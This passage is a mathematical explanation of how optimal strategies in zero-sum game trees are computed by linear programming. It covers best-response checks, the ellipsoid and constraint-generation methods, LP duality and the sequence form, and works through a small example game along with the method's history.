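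## How does "guarantee at least this payoff" become a set of linear inequalities?

The constraints Ex = e and x ≥ 0 describe every plan available to player 1, but they do not separate good plans from bad ones. In 1992 Koller and Megiddo expressed a guaranteed payoff as linear inequalities in the plan's weights, one for each pure strategy of player 2. There can be exponentially many of these inequalities, so their algorithm checks them without listing them all.

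### One inequality per pure strategy of the opponent

A strategy of player 1 guarantees a payoff λ if player 1's expected payoff is at least λ against every strategy of player 2. As with the payoff table, it is enough to check player 2's pure strategies, because the expected payoff against a mixed strategy is a weighted average of the payoffs against pure strategies.

Against one fixed pure strategy, player 2's weights are all 0 or 1. The probability of a leaf is therefore zero if the strategy rules the leaf out. Otherwise it is the chance probability times x(σ₁), where σ₁ is player 1's sequence at the leaf. Player 1's expected payoff is the sum of

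```
payoff · chance probability · x(σ₁)
```

over the leaves that player 2's strategy allows. The payoffs and chance probabilities are fixed numbers, and each term contains only one of player 1's weights, so the sum is linear in x.

For a given λ, finding a strategy that guarantees it is a feasibility problem: player 1 needs any x that satisfies all the constraints. Treating λ as another variable and maximizing it gives the security level:

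```
maximize    λ
subject to  (payoff of x against π) ≥ λ    for every pure strategy π of player 2
            Ex = e,  x ≥ 0
```

The plan constraints allow exactly the realization plans that player 1's strategies can produce, so the program covers all of those strategies and nothing else. Player 1 can convert the optimal plan into a behavior strategy by division, as before.

### The four inequalities of the example game

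In the example game, player 2 has four pure strategies. Against p and s, the immediate ending contributes 0.4 × 5 = 2 and the move l contributes 0.2 × 5 = 1 times its weight. The move c appears in two branches, so its coefficient is 0.2 × 10 + 0.2 × 20 = 6. Working out the other coefficients in the same way gives

```
(p, s)    2 + x(l) + 2x(rL) + 3x(rR) +  6x(c) + 10x(d) ≥ λ
(p, t)    2 + x(l) + 2x(rL) + 3x(rR) + 12x(c) +  7x(d) ≥ λ
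(q, s)    2 + x(l) + 4x(rL) −  x(rR) +  6x(c) + 10x(d) ≥ λ
(q, t)    2 + x(l) + 4x(rL) −  x(rR) + 12x(c) +  7x(d) ≥ λ
```

The constant 2 is 2x(∅), since the empty sequence has weight 1. The weight x(r) does not appear because the game never ends directly after r.

The security plan has x(r) = 1, x(rL) = 2/3, x(rR) = 1/3, x(c) = 1/3 and x(d) = 2/3. Its terms for rL and rR add up to 4/3 + 1 = 7/3 against p and to 8/3 − 1/3 = 7/3 against q. Its terms for c and d add up to 2 + 20/3 = 26/3 against s and to 4 + 14/3 = 26/3 against t. All four left-hand sides equal 2 + 7/3 + 26/3 = 13, so the plan guarantees a payoff of 13.

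To show that no plan guarantees more, take player 2's plan with y(p) = 5/6, y(q) = 1/6, y(s) = 5/9 and y(t) = 4/9, and use it to average the inequalities. The coefficient of x(rL) is 2 against p and 4 against q, so its average is 2 × 5/6 + 4 × 1/6 = 7/3. The coefficient of x(rR) averages 3 × 5/6 − 1/6, which is also 7/3, and those of x(c) and x(d) both average 26/3. Any plan that guarantees λ must therefore satisfy

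```
λ  ≤  2 + x(l) + (7/3)·(x(rL) + x(rR)) + (26/3)·(x(c) + x(d))
   =  2 + x(l) + (7/3)·x(r) + 26/3
   =  13 − (4/3)·x(l)
```

The second line uses the plan equations x(rL) + x(rR) = x(r) and x(c) + x(d) = 1, and the third uses x(l) + x(r) = 1. Since x(l) cannot be negative, λ is at most 13.

The same calculation shows that the security plan is unique. A plan that guarantees 13 must have x(l) = 0, and all four of its payoffs must equal 13 because their average is 13 and none is lower. Equal payoffs against p and q require x(rL) = 2x(rR), equal payoffs against s and t require x(d) = 2x(c), and only one plan meets all these conditions.

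### Checking all the inequalities with one best response

The program has few variables, but the number of inequalities grows with the number of player 2's pure strategies. For the alternating tree with nine moves on each path, player 1's 343 weights must satisfy the 32,768 inequalities that remain after merging player 2's duplicate strategies. Koller and Megiddo's program, as von Stengel describes it, uses sequences for one player and pure strategies for the other.

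Player 1 does not need the whole list to test a particular plan. If the plan earns at least λ against the pure strategy that holds player 1's payoff lowest, it earns at least λ against all of them. That strategy is player 2's best response to the plan in a zero-sum game. (In other games, the test uses an imaginary opponent who only wants to minimize player 1's payoff.) Working backward through player 2's information sets finds it:

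1. For every leaf, multiply the payoff by the chance probability and by player 1's weight for the sequence there.
2. Add the result to a running total for player 2's last move before that leaf. If player 2 has not moved, add it to a separate base sum.
3. At each information set after which player 2 has no further decisions, select the move with the smallest total. Add that total to the total of player 2's own previous move, or to the base sum if there was none.
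4. Repeat step 3 for the earlier information sets, once all the sets that follow them are done. When none are left, the base sum is player 1's lowest expected payoff, and the selected moves form a best response.

Suppose player 1 wants to guarantee 12 and considers always picking r, then choosing L or R with equal probability, and c or d with equal probability. The immediate ending and branch two, where player 2 never moves, contribute 2 + 3 = 5 to the base sum. The totals are 2.5 for p, 1.5 for q, 5 for s and 6.5 for t. Player 2 therefore picks q and s, and player 1 gets 5 + 1.5 + 5 = 11.5. This is less than 12, so the plan violates the inequality for player 2's best response, (q, s).

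Player 2 moves at most once in this game, so step 4 never applies to player 2. It does apply to player 1, who may move twice. Suppose player 2 picks each move with probability 1/2. Player 1 can find a best response by the same procedure, selecting the largest totals instead of the smallest. L has a total of 3 and R a total of 1, so player 1 selects L and adds 3 to the total of r. Since l has a total of 1, player 1 selects r. At the other information set, c has a total of 9 and d a total of 8.5, so player 1 selects c. The best response is (r, L, c), with a payoff of 2 + 3 + 9 = 14. This also proves that player 1's security level is at most 14, because player 2 can keep player 1 from getting more than that by choosing each move with a coin toss.

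When player 2 has many information sets, computing a best response takes much less work than checking each inequality separately. In the tree with nine moves on each path, player 2 has 85 information sets with two moves each. One pass over the 512 leaves, with 85 comparisons, finds a best response and shows whether all 32,768 inequalities hold.

In *Computing Normal-Form Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games is in PPAD*, Cheval, Horn and colleagues (2026) apply the same recursion to games in which a mediator privately recommends a pure strategy to each player. They use it to check that no player would gain by switching to another strategy. A player can have exponentially many alternatives, but one backward pass for each recommended strategy finds the best one.

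### Where each player's perfect recall matters

The backward pass relies on player 2's perfect recall. Cheval and colleagues explain in their proof that only one sequence of the player's own moves leads to each information set, so the sets that follow one move are separate from those that follow another. Player 2 can therefore choose the best move in each group independently, and in step 3 each total is passed back to only one sequence.

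Without perfect recall, this method can fail. Suppose player 2 picks P or Q, forgets which, and later picks u or v. If u is better after P and v is better after Q, the right choice between u and v depends on the forgotten move. Player 2 would have to compare whole combinations of moves, and there can be exponentially many. The inequalities for player 2's pure strategies remain correct, but this method no longer gives an efficient way to test them.

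The backward pass requires only player 1's weight at every leaf, so it doesn't depend on player 1's perfect recall. But the plan equations do, and if player 1 could forget, the program might return weights that no strategy produces. Koller and Megiddo proved that deciding whether a player with imperfect recall can guarantee a given payoff is NP-hard.

### The ellipsoid method

The ellipsoid method, the first polynomial-time algorithm for linear programming, can solve the whole program using only a quick test for violated inequalities. For a fixed λ, it starts with an ellipsoid (a stretched ball) large enough to contain every plan that could guarantee λ, and tests the point at the center. If that point violates an inequality, all the plans that guarantee λ lie on one side of a plane through the center. The method encloses that half of the ellipsoid in a new ellipsoid with a smaller volume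 and tests the new center. It stops when it finds a plan that guarantees λ or when the ellipsoid is too small to contain one.

Hellerstein, Lidbetter and Pirutinsky (2017), in *Solving Zero-sum Games using Best Response Oracles with Applications to Search Games*, describe the test for a game in which only the opponent has a very large number of pure strategies. The algorithm first checks whether the proposed numbers form a valid strategy, which involves only a few constraints. It then computes the opponent's best response and compares the resulting payoff with λ. If the payoff is below λ, the inequality for that best response becomes the next cut. The same steps work for a game tree, with the plan constraints replacing the requirement that probabilities add up to 1.

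The algorithm finds the security level by binary search. In the example game, the level must lie between −5 and 50, the lowest and highest payoffs. If some plan guarantees the midpoint, the search moves to the upper half, and otherwise to the lower half. Ten tests narrow the interval to a width of about 0.05. Since the answer is a fraction whose denominator has a limited number of digits, a manageable number of further tests determines it exactly. The set of plans that guarantee at least λ shrinks as λ rises, and at λ = 13 it is a single point, which has no volume. Standard versions of the ellipsoid method handle such cases by relaxing the inequalities slightly and then rounding the result.

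The number of ellipsoids depends on the number of variables and the number of digits in the payoffs and probabilities, but not on the number of inequalities. Each ellipsoid requires computing at most one best response, which takes polynomial time under perfect recall. Koller and Megiddo's algorithm therefore runs in time polynomial in the size of the tree. Von Stengel calls it the first such algorithm for zero-sum game trees, apart from Romanovskii's overlooked result.

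The argument applies whenever the opponent's best response is easy to find, even if the opponent's strategies do not come from a game tree. In one of Hellerstein and colleagues' examples, a hider places an object in one of n boxes, and a searcher opens the boxes one at a time until the object is found. Each box has a cost, and the searcher wants to keep the total cost low. Ten boxes can be opened in more than 3.6 million orders, but the searcher can find a best response by dividing each box's probability of containing the object by its cost and opening the boxes from the highest ratio to the lowest. The hider's optimal strategy makes each box's probability proportional to its cost, so all the ratios are equal and every order is a best response, just as all four of player 2's pure strategies are best responses to the security plan.

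If the searcher must find two hidden objects, Hellerstein and colleagues know of no efficient way to compute the best search order, so they cannot apply the method. An approximate best response would still give a weaker guarantee. If all payoffs are positive and the algorithm always finds a reply that keeps the opponent's loss within α times the minimum, the resulting strategy guarantees at least the value of the game divided by α, or about 91 percent of the value when α = 1.1.

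Hellerstein and colleagues describe the ellipsoid method as extremely slow and include their version of it only for its theoretical interest.

### Adding inequalities as they are needed

A simpler method uses the same best-response test but solves an ordinary linear program in each round. It keeps a short list of inequalities, finds the plan with the highest λ that satisfies them, and computes a best response to that plan. If the plan's payoff against that response is below λ, the method adds the violated inequality and solves the program again.

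In the example game, we start with the pure strategy (r, L, d), which guarantees 11. Player 2's best response to it is (p, t), so the list begins with the inequality for (p, t).

In the first round, player 1 maximizes λ subject to that inequality alone. The solution is (r, R, c), with λ = 2 + 3 + 12 = 17. This plan is a best response to p and t, but player 2 responds with q and s, which lowers the payoff to 2 − 1 + 6 = 7. The method then adds the inequality for (q, s).

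In the second round, player 1 does best by always picking r and L and picking c with probability 5/9. This gives a payoff of 124/9, or about 13.78, against both (p, t) and (q, s). The best response is (p, s), which gives only 106/9, or about 11.78. With the inequality for (p, s) added, the third program returns the security plan with λ = 13, and no reply gives less than 13.

| Plan tested | λ from the program | Best response | Payoff guaranteed |
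|---|---|---|---|
| r, L, d | – | p, t | 11 |
| r, R, c | 17 | q, s | 7 |
| r, L, and c with probability 5/9 | 13.78 | p, s | 11.78 |
| Security plan | 13 | all four tie | 13 |

The λ from each program is an upper bound on the security level, because the program leaves out some of the constraints. Adding inequalities can only lower this bound. The payoff against the best response is a lower bound, because the tested plan guarantees it. This guaranteed payoff can fall from one round to the next, as it does from 11 to 7, so it makes sense to keep the best plan found so far. After the second round, player 1 knows that the security level lies between 11.78 and 13.78.

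The method never needed the inequality for (q, t). The other three prove that 13 is the maximum when they are weighted by 7/18 for (p, s), 8/18 for (p, t) and 3/18 for (q, s). The weights for p add up to 15/18 = 5/6 and those for s to 10/18 = 5/9, so this mixture has the same realization plan as the one used earlier to average all four inequalities. Hellerstein and colleagues likewise compute the opponent's strategy using only the pure strategies that the best-response test has returned.

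The method must stop because each round before the last adds a new inequality and player 2 has finitely many pure strategies, but this argument does not rule out exponentially many rounds. A popular two-sided version, the double oracle algorithm, keeps a short list of pure strategies for each player. In each round it solves the game restricted to these lists, then adds each player's best response from the full game. Zhang and Sandholm (2024), in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, report that it usually converges within tens or hundreds of rounds, even in very large games, but prove that it can take exponentially many.

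In one example game, both players pick a number and the higher number wins. A win is worth 1 point, or 2 points if the winning number is higher by exactly one. The best response is never more than one above the highest number already on the lists, so that highest number rises by at most one each round until the algorithm reaches the only equilibrium, where both players pick the largest number. If the players write their numbers in binary, one digit at a time, k digits allow 2ᵏ numbers. The size of the game's description as a set of states and transitions grows only in proportion to k, but the algorithm needs about 2ᵏ rounds on average from random starting numbers.

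That game would itself be exponentially large if written out as a tree. Zhang and Sandholm also construct small game trees on which the algorithm needs exponentially many rounds, but only if it starts from unfavorable strategies and breaks every tie in the worst possible way. They note that two variants designed for game trees, sequence-form double oracle and extensive-form double oracle, always finish in a number of rounds polynomial in the size of the game.

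## How does duality shrink the program to the size of the tree?

Koller and Megiddo's 1992 program has an inequality for every pure strategy of player 2, so even an algorithm that looks up only the violated inequalities works with an exponentially long list. Linear programming duality, which pairs every linear program with a second one, makes the list short enough to write out. For the alternating tree with nine moves on each path, 171 inequalities and 86 extra variables replace 32,768 inequalities.

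### Weak and strong duality

Consider a linear program with two variables:

```
maximize    5a + 4b
subject to   a + b ≤ 10
            2a + b ≤ 16
            a, b ≥ 0
```

The values a = 6 and b = 4 satisfy the constraints and give 46. Trying other values can't prove that 46 is the maximum, but adding up the constraints can. Three times the first constraint plus the second gives

```
3(a + b) + (2a + b) ≤ 3·10 + 16,    or    5a + 4b ≤ 46
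```

Other weights also produce upper bounds, as long as the weights are not negative and the combined coefficients of a and b are at least 5 and 4. For example, five times the first constraint gives 5a + 5b ≤ 50, and since b is not negative, 5a + 4b is at most 50 too. Finding the weights with the lowest bound is itself a linear program:

```
minimize    10w₁ + 16w₂
subject to  w₁ + 2w₂ ≥ 5
            w₁ +  w₂ ≥ 4
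            w₁, w₂ ≥ 0
```

This is the dual program, and the original is the primal program. The dual has a variable for each primal constraint and a constraint for each primal variable. The previous section's proof that no plan guarantees more than 13 used this kind of argument, with player 2's probabilities as the weights.

In general, let M be a matrix of coefficients and let b and c be lists of numbers. The primal program is to maximize c·z subject to Mz ≤ b and z ≥ 0, where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The dual is to minimize b·w subject to Mᵀw ≥ c and w ≥ 0, where Mᵀ is M with its rows and columns exchanged. For any z and w that satisfy their constraints,

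```
c·z  ≤  (Mᵀw)·z  =  w·(Mz)  ≤  w·b
```

The first step holds because z is nonnegative and Mᵀw is at least c, and the last holds because w is nonnegative and Mz is at most b. So every permissible solution of one program bounds the value of the other, which is called weak duality. If a permissible z and a permissible w give the same value, both are optimal.

Strong duality, which is harder to prove than weak duality, states that if both programs have feasible solutions, then both have optimal solutions with equal values. Some choice of weights therefore gives a bound equal to the optimal value. *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality* (von Stengel, 2022) gives the standard proof, which starts from the Lemma of Farkas. The lemma states that if a system Mz ≤ b, z ≥ 0 has no solution, then some nonnegative combination of the inequalities Mz ≤ b has only nonnegative coefficients on the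 left and a negative number on the right, which no z ≥ 0 can satisfy.

To get from the lemma to strong duality, put the constraints of both programs into one system and add the requirement b·w ≤ c·z. If this system had no solution, the lemma would supply nonnegative ẑ, ŵ and t with

```
Mẑ ≤ t·b,    Mᵀŵ ≥ t·c,    b·ŵ < c·ẑ
```

If t is positive, dividing ẑ and ŵ by t gives permissible solutions of the two programs that violate weak duality. If t is zero, either c·ẑ is positive or b·ŵ is negative. Adding ever larger multiples of ẑ to a permissible z, or of ŵ to a permissible w, then improves the value of one program without limit. This is also impossible, because any permissible solution of the other program bounds that value. The combined system must therefore have a solution, and by weak duality the two programs have equal values at that solution.

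Games require two adjustments. The dual variable of an equation can have either sign, because an equation remains true when multiplied by a negative number. If the primal is a minimization, the dual maximizes a lower bound instead of minimizing an upper bound.

### The payoff matrix for sequences

To apply duality to a game tree, we need to collect its payoffs in a matrix. The sequence-form payoff matrix A has a row for each of player 1's sequences and a column for each of player 2's. For every leaf, we multiply the payoff by the probability of the chance moves on the path to it and add the result to the entry for the two players' sequences at that leaf. In the example game, this gives the following entries.

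| | ∅ | p | q | s | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | 0.4·5 = 2 | | | | |
| l | 0.2·5 = 1 | | | | |
| r | | | | | |
| rL | | 0.2·10 = 2 | 0.2·20 = 4 | | |
| rR | | 0.2·15 = 3 | 0.2·(−5) = −1 | | |
| c | 0.2·10 = 2 | | | 0.2·20 = 4 | 0.2·50 = 10 |
| d | 0.2·20 = 4 | | | 0.2·30 = 6 | 0.2·15 = 3 |

Blank entries are zero. The row for r is blank because the game never ends directly after r, and the entry for c and p is blank because no path contains both moves. The column for ∅ contains the leaves where player 2 has not moved, such as both endings of branch two.

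Each of the 12 leaves has its own entry here, but leaves that differ only in chance moves would share one. If chance ended the game immediately with payoff 4 in 30 percent of plays and payoff 8 in another 10 percent, the top left entry would be 0.3·4 + 0.1·8 = 2, and neither player's problem would change.

The expected payoff is the sum of A(σ₁, σ₂)·x(σ₁)·y(σ₂) over all pairs of sequences, or xᵀAy in matrix notation. It has the same form as the expected payoff in an ordinary payoff table, with sequences in place of pure strategies.

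### The opponent's best response and its dual

Suppose that player 1 has settled on a plan x. Multiplying each row of A by the weight of its sequence and adding up the columns gives the vector Aᵀx, which has one number for each of player 2's sequences. These are the base sum and the move totals from which the backward pass in the previous section started. Player 2 wants to make player 1's payoff small and therefore solves

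```
minimize    (Aᵀx)·y
subject to  Fy = f,  y ≥ 0
```

This is a linear program because x is fixed and only y varies. Take the plan from the previous section in which player 1 always picks r and makes both other choices with equal probability. The program is then

```
minimize    5y(∅) + 2.5y(p) + 1.5y(q) + 5y(s) + 6.5y(t)
subject to            y(∅) = 1
            −y(∅) + y(p) + y(q) = 0
            −y(∅) + y(s) + y(t) = 0
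            y ≥ 0
```

Player 2 does best with q and s, which hold player 1 to 11.5.

For the dual, multiply the three equations by numbers v₀, v₁ and v₂ and add them up:

```
(v₀ − v₁ − v₂)·y(∅) + v₁·y(p) + v₁·y(q) + v₂·y(s) + v₂·y(t) = v₀
```

The weights y are not negative. If none of the coefficients on the left exceeds the corresponding coefficient of player 1's payoff, that payoff is therefore at least v₀ whatever player 2 does. The dual program looks for the highest v₀ that this argument can prove:

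```
maximize    v₀
subject to  v₀ − v₁ − v₂ ≤ 5
            v₁ ≤ 2.5
            v₁ ≤ 1.5
            v₂ ≤ 5
            v₂ ≤ 6.5
```

The largest allowed values are v₁ = 1.5, v₂ = 5 and v₀ = 5 + 1.5 + 5 = 11.5. Smaller values such as v₁ = 1 and v₂ = 4 also satisfy the constraints, but with them we can prove only that player 1 gets at least 10.

In matrix notation, the dual is to maximize f·v subject to Fᵀv ≤ Aᵀx. It has one variable for each of player 2's information sets, here v₁ for {p, q} and v₂ for {s, t}. It also has a variable v₀ for the root, which corresponds to the equation y(∅) = 1. The first entry of f is 1 and the rest are 0, so f·v = v₀.

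For this kind of program, the backward pass proves strong duality directly. The smallest total at each information set and the final base sum satisfy all the constraints on v. The moves the pass selects form a plan y that holds player 1's payoff to exactly that base sum. These solutions to the two programs have equal values, so both are optimal.

### Letting player 1's plan vary

Player 1 wants the plan whose worst case is best. Written with player 2's original problem, this is a maximization with a minimization inside it, and the inner objective multiplies x by y. After the switch to the dual, player 1 maximizes over x the largest v₀ that satisfies Fᵀv ≤ Aᵀx. Two nested maximizations are the same as one maximization over both sets of variables:

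```
maximize    f·v
subject to  Ex = e,  x ≥ 0
            Fᵀv ≤ Aᵀx
```

Player 2's variables y have disappeared, and x and v appear in separate terms, so treating x as unknown keeps every constraint linear.

By weak duality, if x and v satisfy the constraints, the plan x earns player 1 at least v₀ against every opponent strategy. By strong duality, every plan has some feasible v for which v₀ equals the plan's worst-case payoff. The program's optimal value is therefore player 1's security level.

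For the example game, the complete program is

```
maximize    v₀
subject to  v₀ − v₁ − v₂ ≤ 2x(∅) + x(l) + 2x(c) + 4x(d)      (∅)
            v₁ ≤ 2x(rL) + 3x(rR)                              (p)
            v₁ ≤ 4x(rL) −  x(rR)                              (q)
            v₂ ≤  4x(c) + 6x(d)                               (s)
            v₂ ≤ 10x(c) + 3x(d)                               (t)

            x(∅) = 1
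            x(l) + x(r) = x(∅)
            x(rL) + x(rR) = x(r)
            x(c) + x(d) = x(∅)
            x(∅), x(l), x(r), x(rL), x(rR), x(c), x(d) ≥ 0
```

The variables v₀, v₁ and v₂ can have either sign. The right-hand sides of the first five constraints are the columns of A, with player 2's sequence for each in brackets.

Under the security plan, with x(r) = 1, x(rL) = 2/3 and x(c) = 1/3, the right-hand sides for p and q are 4/3 + 1 and 8/3 − 1/3, so v₁ can be at most 7/3. For s and t they are 4/3 + 4 and 10/3 + 2, so v₂ can be at most 16/3. The right-hand side for ∅ is 2 + 2/3 + 8/3 = 16/3, and the maximum for this plan is

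```
v₀ = 16/3 + 7/3 + 16/3 = 13
```

### From products to sums

The four inequalities of the previous program for this game are still present in the compact one, in pieces. Adding the constraints for ∅, p and s cancels v₁ and v₂ and leaves

```
v₀ ≤ 2x(∅) + x(l) + 2x(rL) + 3x(rR) + 6x(c) + 10x(d)
```

which is the old inequality for (p, s), with v₀ in place of λ. Choosing q instead of p, or t instead of s, gives the other three. The compact program states the consequences of each move once, and v₁ and v₂ connect them, so there is no need to write out the combinations.

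This saves nothing here because player 2 has only two information sets. But if player 2 had 30 parallel information sets with two moves each, the old program would need 2³⁰ inequalities, more than a billion, while the compact one would need only 61 inequalities and 30 extra variables.

Some games require player 2 to move several times in succession. The constraint for a move c at an information set h then takes the form

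```
v(h) ≤ (total for σₕc) + sum of v(k) over the sets k that come next after σₕc
```

where the total is the entry of Aᵀx for the sequence σₕc. A chain of these constraints from the last information sets back to the root does the same job as the backward pass, without the program having to know player 1's plan in advance.

### Player 2's program

The derivation works equally well from the other side. For a fixed y, player 1's best response maximizes x·(Ay) subject to Ex = e and x ≥ 0. Its dual is to minimize e·u subject to Eᵀu ≥ Ay, with one variable for each of player 1's information sets and one for the root. Letting y vary gives

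```
minimize    e·u
subject to  Fy = f,  y ≥ 0
            Eᵀu ≥ Ay
```

This finds the plan with which player 2 can hold player 1's expected payoff to the lowest possible amount. Let u₁, u₂ and u₃ belong to {l, r}, {L, R} and {c, d}. With y(∅) replaced by 1, the inequalities for the example game are

```
u₀ − u₁ − u₃ ≥ 2                           (∅)
u₁ ≥ 1                                     (l)
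u₁ − u₂ ≥ 0                                (r)
u₂ ≥ 2y(p) + 4y(q)                         (rL)
u₂ ≥ 3y(p) − y(q)                          (rR)
u₃ ≥ 2 + 4y(s) + 10y(t)                    (c)
u₃ ≥ 4 + 6y(s) + 3y(t)                     (d)
```

The constraint for r shows how the program handles consecutive moves. Player 1 earns nothing immediately after r but moves again at {L, R}, so u₁ must be at least u₂. In the previous section, the plan with y(p) = 5/6 and y(s) = 5/9 capped player 1's guarantee at 13. Under that plan, the lowest permissible values are u₁ = u₂ = 7/3 and u₃ = 26/3, which again give u₀ = 13.

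That both programs end at 13 is no coincidence, because they are duals of each other. In player 1's program, the equations Ex = e have u as their dual variables, and the inequalities Fᵀv ≤ Aᵀx have y. Any permissible solutions of the two programs satisfy

```
f·v  =  y·(Fᵀv)  ≤  y·(Aᵀx)  =  xᵀAy  =  x·(Ay)  ≤  x·(Eᵀu)  =  e·u
```

where the first step uses Fy = f and the last uses Ex = e. In the middle is the expected payoff when the two plans meet. It can't be below what x guarantees or above what y allows. By strong duality, the best guarantee and the lowest ceiling coincide, and this proves the minimax theorem for zero-sum game trees without any reference to a payoff table.

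Von Stengel recounts that in October 1947 Dantzig explained his early ideas on linear programming to von Neumann, who responded with an impromptu lecture on duality. Von Neumann conjectured that duality was equivalent to the minimax theorem he had proved in 1928. Deriving the minimax theorem from duality is easy, and the method for game trees needs only this direction. The converse is harder to prove. Dantzig's 1951 proof needs an extra assumption about the solution of a certain game, and von Stengel shows that this assumption almost proves duality by itself. Ilan Adler closed this gap in 2013. Von Stengel then extended Dantzig's game so that any maximin strategy either yields an optimal solution of the linear program or proves that there is none.

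### Counting variables, constraints and entries

Player 1's program has one variable for each of player 1's sequences, one for each of player 2's information sets, and one for the root. It has one equation for each of player 1's information sets, one for the empty sequence, and one inequality for each of player 2's sequences. For the example game, that makes 7 + 3 = 10 variables and 4 + 5 = 9 constraints, not counting the requirement that the weights be nonnegative. Player 2's program has 9 variables and 10 constraints, because taking the dual swaps the number of variables with the number of constraints.

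The program's size also depends on the number of nonzero entries in A, since software for linear programs can store just those. A would outgrow the tree if most of its cells were nonzero, but each leaf contributes to only one entry, so A has at most as many nonzero entries as the tree has leaves. For the alternating tree with nine moves on each path, A has 343 × 171 = 58,653 cells, but at most 512 of them, less than 1%, are nonzero.

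The constraint matrices are sparse as well. In E, the row for an information set has a 1 for every move there and a single −1, and the top row has a single 1. E therefore has one nonzero entry for each of player 1's sequences and one for each of player 1's information sets, or 7 + 3 = 10 in the example. F has 5 + 2 = 7 nonzero entries and A has 12, for a total of 29.

Counting the tree's points and branches gives a general bound. If the tree has n points, it has n − 1 branches.

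- Every move of a player labels at least one branch, and no branch carries two moves. With the two empty sequences, the players have at most (n − 1) + 2 = n + 1 sequences between them.
- Every information set contains at least one decision point, and decision points are not leaves. The information sets and the leaves together therefore number at most n.

The three matrices together have at most 2n + 1 nonzero entries. The two-round tree with 30 decisions has 91 points, and its program reaches the limit of 183 nonzero entries if none of the tree's payoffs is zero.

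| Game | Points in the tree | Variables | Constraints | Nonzero entries | Entries in the merged payoff table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example game | 21 | 10 | 9 | 29 | 24 |
| Three-card Kuhn poker | 55 | 20 | 20 | 68 | 1,728 |
| Two-round tree, 30 decisions | 91 | 63 | 62 | 183 | about 32 billion |
| Alternating tree, nine moves per path | 1,023 | 429 | 343 | 1,282 | about 2.1 billion |

The counts are for player 1's program and assume no payoff is zero. In the example game, the payoff table has slightly fewer entries than the compact program, but in three-card poker it already has 25 times as many.

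Von Stengel and colleagues define the size of a game as the amount of data needed to specify it, which is proportional to the number of points in the tree. The program's size is linear in this measure. Its entries can have more digits than the numbers in the tree because they contain products of chance probabilities. But a product has at most as many digits as its factors combined, so the entries remain manageable even if a path contains many chance moves.

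### Who found the method

The step that lets x and v vary together does not depend on game trees. In 1953, Abraham Charnes studied zero-sum games in which the players' mixed strategies must satisfy additional linear constraints. *A Note on Minimax (Maximin) Programming* (*Management Science*, 1976) credits him with showing that these constrained games and linear programs are equivalent. Von Stengel's survey points out that an ordinary payoff table is the simplest case. If E and F are single rows of ones and e and f are both 1, the constraints only require each player's probabilities to add up to 1, and the compact program becomes the one for a payoff table. Charnes's work did not provide a way to turn a game tree into a constrained game without listing pure strategies.

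Romanovskii constructed a constrained game equivalent to the sequence form in a three-page article in the Soviet Academy of Sciences' journal *Doklady*, which received it in December 1961. The journal's archive lists it as Romanovsky (1962), *Reduction of a game with complete memory to a matricial game*, where "complete memory" means perfect recall. In 1970, Elena Yanovskaya weakened the assumption of perfect recall. Romanovskii's Russian article also appeared in English in *Soviet Mathematics*, but English-speaking game theorists overlooked both results until the 1990s.

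Meanwhile, a compact linear program for a special class of trees appeared in the West. Ponssard (1974), in *A Note on the L-P Formulation of Zero-Sum Sequential Games*, considered games in which chance picks one of K states and reveals it only to player 1. Player 1 then picks one of I moves, and player 2, who sees the move but not the state, picks one of J replies. If p(k) is the probability of state k and a(k, i, j) the payoff, player 1's program is

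```
maximize    w(1) + … + w(I)
subject to  w(i) ≤ sum over k of p(k)·a(k, i, j)·x(i | k)    for every i and j
            sum over i of x(i | k) = 1                       for every k
            x(i | k) ≥ 0                                     for every i and k
```

where x(i | k) is the probability of move i in state k. There is one extra variable w(i) for each move i, because player 2 has one information set for each move that player 1 can make. Ponssard could use behavior strategies directly because neither player moves twice in these games. No products of a player's own move probabilities arise, and the probability of a move is already its realization weight.

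Ponssard also noted that the program has KI + I variables and K + IJ constraints, whereas the payoff table has Iᴷ rows and Jᴵ columns. With ten states, ten moves and ten replies, the program has 110 variables and 110 constraints, and the table has ten billion rows and ten billion columns. After a rescaling of the variables, player 2's program is the dual of player 1's. Ponssard used this to reprove a known result about how the value of the game depends on the probabilities of the states. As a function of those probabilities, the value is the smallest concave function that is nowhere below the value of the game in which player 1 has to move without knowing the state. This makes it possible to calculate what player 1's private information is worth.

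Selten's strategy spaces (1988) and Koller and Megiddo's program (1992) were partial solutions for general game trees with perfect recall. Von Stengel then used sequences for both players, in a 1993 report and in the 1996 paper *Efficient Computation of Behavior Strategies*, which introduced the name "sequence form". Koller, Megiddo and von Stengel presented the method to computer scientists in 1994, in *Fast algorithms for finding randomized strategies in game trees*.

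## What does the solution tell each player?

Player 1's program and player 2's program are duals of each other, so a solver can get the solutions to both by solving one. Von Stengel notes that standard algorithms usually compute a dual solution along with the primal one, because the dual solution proves that the primal one is optimal. For the example game, a single run produces a plan for each player and a value for each information set.

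| | Optimal plan | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | l 0, r 1, rL 2/3, rR 1/3, c 1/3, d 2/3 | 13 at the root, 7/3 at {l, r}, 7/3 at {L, R}, 26/3 at {c, d} |
| Player 2 | p 5/6, q 1/6, s 5/9, t 4/9 | 13 at the root, 7/3 at {p, q}, 16/3 at {s, t} |

All the values are in terms of player 1's payoff, so player 2 wants low ones.

### Why the two plans form an equilibrium

Player 1's plan guarantees an average payoff of at least 13, and player 2's plan limits player 1's average to at most 13. The two numbers are equal by the minimax theorem, which follows from strong duality, as shown in the previous section.

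Player 1's plan guarantees an expected payoff of at least 13 whatever player 2 does, and player 2's plan limits that payoff to at most 13 whatever player 1 does. If both use these plans, player 1's expected payoff is therefore exactly 13, and neither player can gain by switching alone. The plans are best responses to each other, so they form a Nash equilibrium.

Conversely, every equilibrium of a zero-sum game consists of two optimal plans. Suppose that x and y are best responses to each other and that player 1's payoff is w. Player 2 has no better reply to x than y, so x guarantees player 1 at least w. Player 1 has no better reply to y than x, so y limits player 1 to at most w. Therefore w is the most that player 1 can guarantee and the lowest limit that player 2 can impose, so it is the value of the game and both plans are optimal.

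The players therefore don't need to coordinate. If each has several optimal plans, any optimal plan for player 1 forms an equilibrium with any optimal plan for player 2. Player 1 can compute x, ignore the rest of the solution, and still be sure of averaging at least 13.

### What an information set is worth

A player 1 who has to choose between c and d expects 21⅔ on average, not 26/3. The difference comes from the probability of getting there. Chance leads to {c, d} with probability 0.4, and 0.4 × 21⅔ = 26/3. In general,

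```
value of h  =  (probability that chance and the opponent allow play to reach h)
               × (expected payoff from h on, if the owner plays optimally there)
```

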